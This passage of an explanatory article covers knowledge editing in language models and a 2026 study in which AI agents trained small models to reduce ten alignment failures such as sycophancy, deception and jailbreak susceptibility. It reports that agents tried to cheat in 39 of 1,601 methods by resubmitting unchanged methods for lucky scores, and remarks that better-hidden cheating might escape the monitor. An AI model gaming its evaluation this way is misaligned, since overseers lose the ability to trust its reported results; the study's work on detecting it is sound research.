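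Causal tracing has been useful at a coarser level. It showed that the last word of the subject, such as "Needle" in "Space Needle", is important for recalling a fact, and ROME works better on average when it targets that word. Hase and colleagues still think that research on how models work will probably improve editing at some point.

The tests of editing are also limited. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), earlier evaluations of ROME used only simple paraphrases. They did not test, for example, whether a model edited to change Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics would also say that he is a linguist. The paper argues that edits change sometimes brittle patterns of wording more than they change knowledge. An edit can therefore have a rewrite score near 1 without repairing the fault.

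### Automated researchers and ten failures

A different approach is to define the unwanted behaviour, measure it and try many ways of training it away. Like adversarial training, this doesn't depend on finding a cause inside the network. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton presented an AI agent that reduced several faults in language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported success with all ten failures they tried to mitigate.

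The ten failures include sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They then let five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on it in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Separate agents first survey the research on the failure.
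2. Each of the five agents reads the survey and the results so far, then proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it.
3. A monitoring program checks the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program tests the model and shares the score with all five agents, who then try again.

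The agents never see the test questions. Their score is based on the fraction of the possible improvement they achieve on each of three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions):

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8, it has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so a method gets zero if it leaves one benchmark unimproved, however much it improves the others. Chen and colleagues also disqualify any method that clearly lowers the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

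These rules address many of the weaknesses of earlier repair experiments. Chen and colleagues tested the results on another benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model there for all ten failures. They also used Petri, which simulates longer conversations, and found improvements for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents could optimise for only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

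The methods reduced the failures significantly, but the models still showed them in some cases. The study's title limits the claim to failures that researchers have already characterised well, which makes it narrower than the title of the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each person had written a paper on one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and tested it the same way they tested the agents' methods.

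The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans. For three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The agents received a score after every attempt and could improve their methods, while the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the method works. The human participants may not represent the strongest researchers in the field. The comparison shows that many attempts with feedback can beat a single attempt by an expert, but not that the agents have better ideas.

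A second experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence about the value of expertise. They started 30 new runs with a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. The agents in both could use the same survey of human research, so the result shows only that an additional idea from an expert made little difference.

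### Did the agents need a diagnosis?

The agents received a definition of the failure, the names of the benchmarks and the model's initial scores. They did not need a picture of the model's behaviour or an account of its internal causes. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which doesn't require knowing which neurons or training examples made the model agree with users. For these ten failures, a clear definition and several good measurements were enough for a substantial improvement.

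But the agents did benefit from earlier diagnoses. Many of their methods against jailbreaks edited the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations. Other researchers had found, by studying the inside of models, that this pattern controls whether a model refuses a request. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though a single run is only weak evidence that the survey matters.

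The study also didn't compare agents that had diagnostic tools with agents that had none. Such tools might have led to better methods or saved time. Whether they help matters more for larger models and longer tasks, where one attempt can take days and an agent doesn't have time for 150.

Benchmarks are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks, and the models may have lost abilities that the three capability tests don't cover. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents tried to cheat with 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but an agent that hid its cheating better might not be caught.

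*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research can look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. This is most likely in tasks where people can't easily judge the result. Chen and colleagues avoided such tasks by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. They accept that their approach has nothing to optimise for when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.
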